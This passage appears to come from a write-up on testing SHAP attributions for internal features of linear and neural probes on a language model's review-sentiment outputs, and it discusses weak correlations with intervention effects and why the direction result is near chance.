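SHAP had modest but statistically significant correlations with the size of the effect, and no significant correlations with its direction. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 internal features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests, though the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one. On the neural probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that their attributions are accurate for the language model.

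Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so they knew where the sentiment had changed. After they added a clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP ranked an internal feature affected by the edit above an unaffected one 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results are weaker evidence about SHAP itself than they seem. Xie and Al-Moubayed could calculate exact Shapley values for a linear probe, so estimation errors can't explain the weak correlations there. The correlations may be weak because the probe differs from the language model, since it learned from the reviews' true labels and not from the model's outputs.

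The near-zero result for direction also has a mathematical cause. In the linear probe, an internal feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets were random samples from the same data, so the sign of that difference is mostly chance. For example, with a weight of 2, a test average of 0.51 and a background average of 0.50, the score is 0.02, but a different background sample averaging 0.52 would make it −0.02. Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem, but they correlated only weakly with direction, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, counting only active internal features.

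A better test would be to train the probe to predict the language model's own preference between "wonderful" and "awful". Repeating the same interventions would then show how much of the gap came from training it on the true labels.
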